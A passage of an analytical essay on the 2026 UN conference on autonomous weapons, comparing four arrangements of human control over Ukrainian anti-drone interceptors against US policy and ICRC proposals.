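The Review Conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference did not give them a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to a Reuters report summarised in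 Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026).

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Both descriptions are accurate, because the conference agreed for the first time to produce an instrument but placed no immediate obligation on interceptor crews or manufacturers.

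#### Ukraine's position

Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, according to *The Guardian*'s account in LB.ua. Ukraine does not appear to have published a rule on the final decision as detailed as the American directive. The practices described earlier differ. SkyFall insists on confirmation of each kill, MaXon's operator only has to select the target, and the head of Brave1 spoke of people mostly "on the loop".

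All three could be true of different weapons, but a treaty would affect them differently. A requirement to confirm every target on camera would prohibit the one-click system, while limits on area, time and target type might allow it. Ukraine's support for a protocol therefore doesn't show which of these practices it would give up.

### Four arrangements compared

The table compares four ways to involve a person in an attack. With advance approval, a commander authorises attacks on a type of target within a set area and time, and software chooses the individual targets.

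| Arrangement | What the person knows | When they decide | What they can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final confirmation | The radar track, and the camera image if it is clear enough | Usually in the last seconds | The attack, by doing nothing; almost nothing after the order |
| One-click selection | Usually a radar track and any flight plans they have | Before or at launch | The attack, if there is a cancel command and the link works |
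| Veto | What the screen shows about an attack already under way | After software has chosen the target | Only an attack they notice in time, over a working link |
| Advance approval | The area, the period and the type of target, but not the individual aircraft | Minutes or hours beforehand | Later attacks, by switching the system off; those in flight only over a working link |

#### Final confirmation

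If a person must confirm the target on camera, that person has the best evidence, and a lost link or a distracted operator can't cause a wrong hit. The directive would treat the weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only the target the operator selected.

Confirmation satisfies Article 36's account of human control only if the operator can recognise the object and has time to refuse. Otherwise confirmation is a formality, and it would be better for the drone to break off. A designer could make it break off by disabling the confirmation button until the target is large enough in the picture to recognise. This would prevent operators from approving targets they can't recognise, but it would also let some real Shaheds through.

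#### One-click selection

An operator who chooses a target from a radar track has more time to call a neighbouring crew or check flight plans, but the software has to find the same object later. Under the directive, a weapon that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected target, or a specific group of selected targets, is within its sensor's reach.

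That condition can be hard to meet. A camera with a 60-degree view covers a strip about 920 metres wide at a distance of 800 metres. If three interceptors chase one Shahed, as Bot's crew sometimes sees, each interceptor's camera may also show the other two. Unless the software can distinguish the Shahed from the interceptors, the operator's selection of the Shahed doesn't determine what the drone hits. Crews could keep other aircraft out of the area or separate them by height, but the unit would need to show that these measures work in a raid.

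Both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions depend on what the operator can answer for. That includes choosing the track, but not a recognition error the operator had no means of seeing. Responsibility for that error goes back to the developer and to the commander who accepted the software.

#### Veto

Under a veto, a person's silence counts as permission, and the experiments described earlier give reasons to doubt that overloaded supervisors will notice a wrong target. The duty to cancel an attack offers little protection if one supervisor has to watch twelve attacks at once.

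The directive allows this veto arrangement and may exempt it from senior review when it is used for local defence. The ICRC's call for effective supervision is harder to satisfy. To help meet it, a commander could limit simultaneous attacks to the number one person can follow, and make the drone break off if the link fails before the supervisor has seen the target. These limits would reduce the speed and resistance to jamming that lead commanders to choose a veto.

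#### Advance approval

Under the directive, a weapon that relies on advance approval is autonomous, because a type of target, such as "a particular model of tank or aircraft", isn't a specific target group. Permission to attack all Geran-2s in a zone therefore differs from selecting six Geran-2s in one formation.

The ICRC's limits can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose six friendly drones an hour pass through a zone, and the software wrongly locks onto 2 per cent of friendly objects. A ten-minute approval exposes one friendly drone on average, so the expected number of wrong locks is 0.02, compared with 1.2 for a ten-hour approval, which exposes 60 drones. If radar shows when a raid will arrive, a commander can approve only those few minutes instead of the whole night.

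Area limits also affect proportionality. Someone who approves a zone containing a town has accepted interceptions above it, even if none occur. Excluding the town would help keep wreckage off houses without anyone having to act in the final seconds. This works only if the interceptor can determine its position, and a Shahed may escape by flying over the town.

A commander with reliable flight plans for an almost empty zone may understand the risk better than an operator looking at one second of blurred video. But conditions can change after the commander gives advance approval. If a helicopter diverts into the zone five minutes later, somebody has to be able to suspend the approval before an interceptor targets the aircraft.

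### The easiest case or the first step

Defence against unmanned weapons is the strongest case for autonomous attack. The intended target has no crew, it may kill people if the defenders do nothing, and a person sometimes can't react in time. Ukraine's airspace is also closed to airliners, so an interceptor can't hit one by mistake. Even read strictly, the ICRC's proposals would allow an autonomous interceptor within suitable limits.

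Opponents worry that as developers improve the guidance, crews will get used to trusting it and officials will learn to approve it quickly, and that an army could then use the same technology and habits against people. The UN human rights office warned before the Review Conference that autonomous weapons targeting people could reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, Anews reports. An interceptor costing a few thousand dollars would make some of the parts for such weapons cheaper.

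Interceptor software doesn't automatically work against ground targets. A detector trained to find Shaheds against the sky can't recognise a soldier in a trench, and its training doesn't prepare it to detect whether that soldier is surrendering. The steering program is easier to reuse because it follows whatever object the detector marks. But Ukraine and Russia were using automatic terminal guidance against ground targets before the one-click interceptor appeared, so interceptors can't have been the only way to develop it.

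American policy has kept one limit on automatic weapons while widening an exception. Phalanx guns have fired automatically since 1980, and the 2012 directive's exception for local defence excluded weapons that target humans. The 2023 version still limited the exception to materiel targets but extended it to weapons that protect unmanned vehicles and vessels. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as it targets equipment. The change is some evidence for opponents' fear that exceptions will grow, though the exception does not yet cover weapons that target people, which concern them most.

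In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). The Pentagon also said that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and cited the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a separate dispute in which the Pentagon pressured the AI company Anthropic for refusing to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Neither development depended on interceptor drones. The loosening of human control that opponents fear is happening, but there is little evidence that anti-drone defence is causing it.

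Operators who have learned to trust the software against Shahed drones may bring that trust with them if they later supervise a weapon aimed at vehicles or people. This concern is plausible but unproven, because no study has followed operators from one kind of weapon to the other.

States could allow autonomous defence against drones and prohibit autonomous attacks on people, as the ICRC proposes. An exception for "materiel", the American term, would cover a crewed helicopter as well as a Shahed, because both are equipment. Limiting the exception to "unmanned aircraft" would prohibit a drone from attacking a helicopter without human approval, even though the pilot's death would be, in the directive's language, a consequence of attacking a machine.
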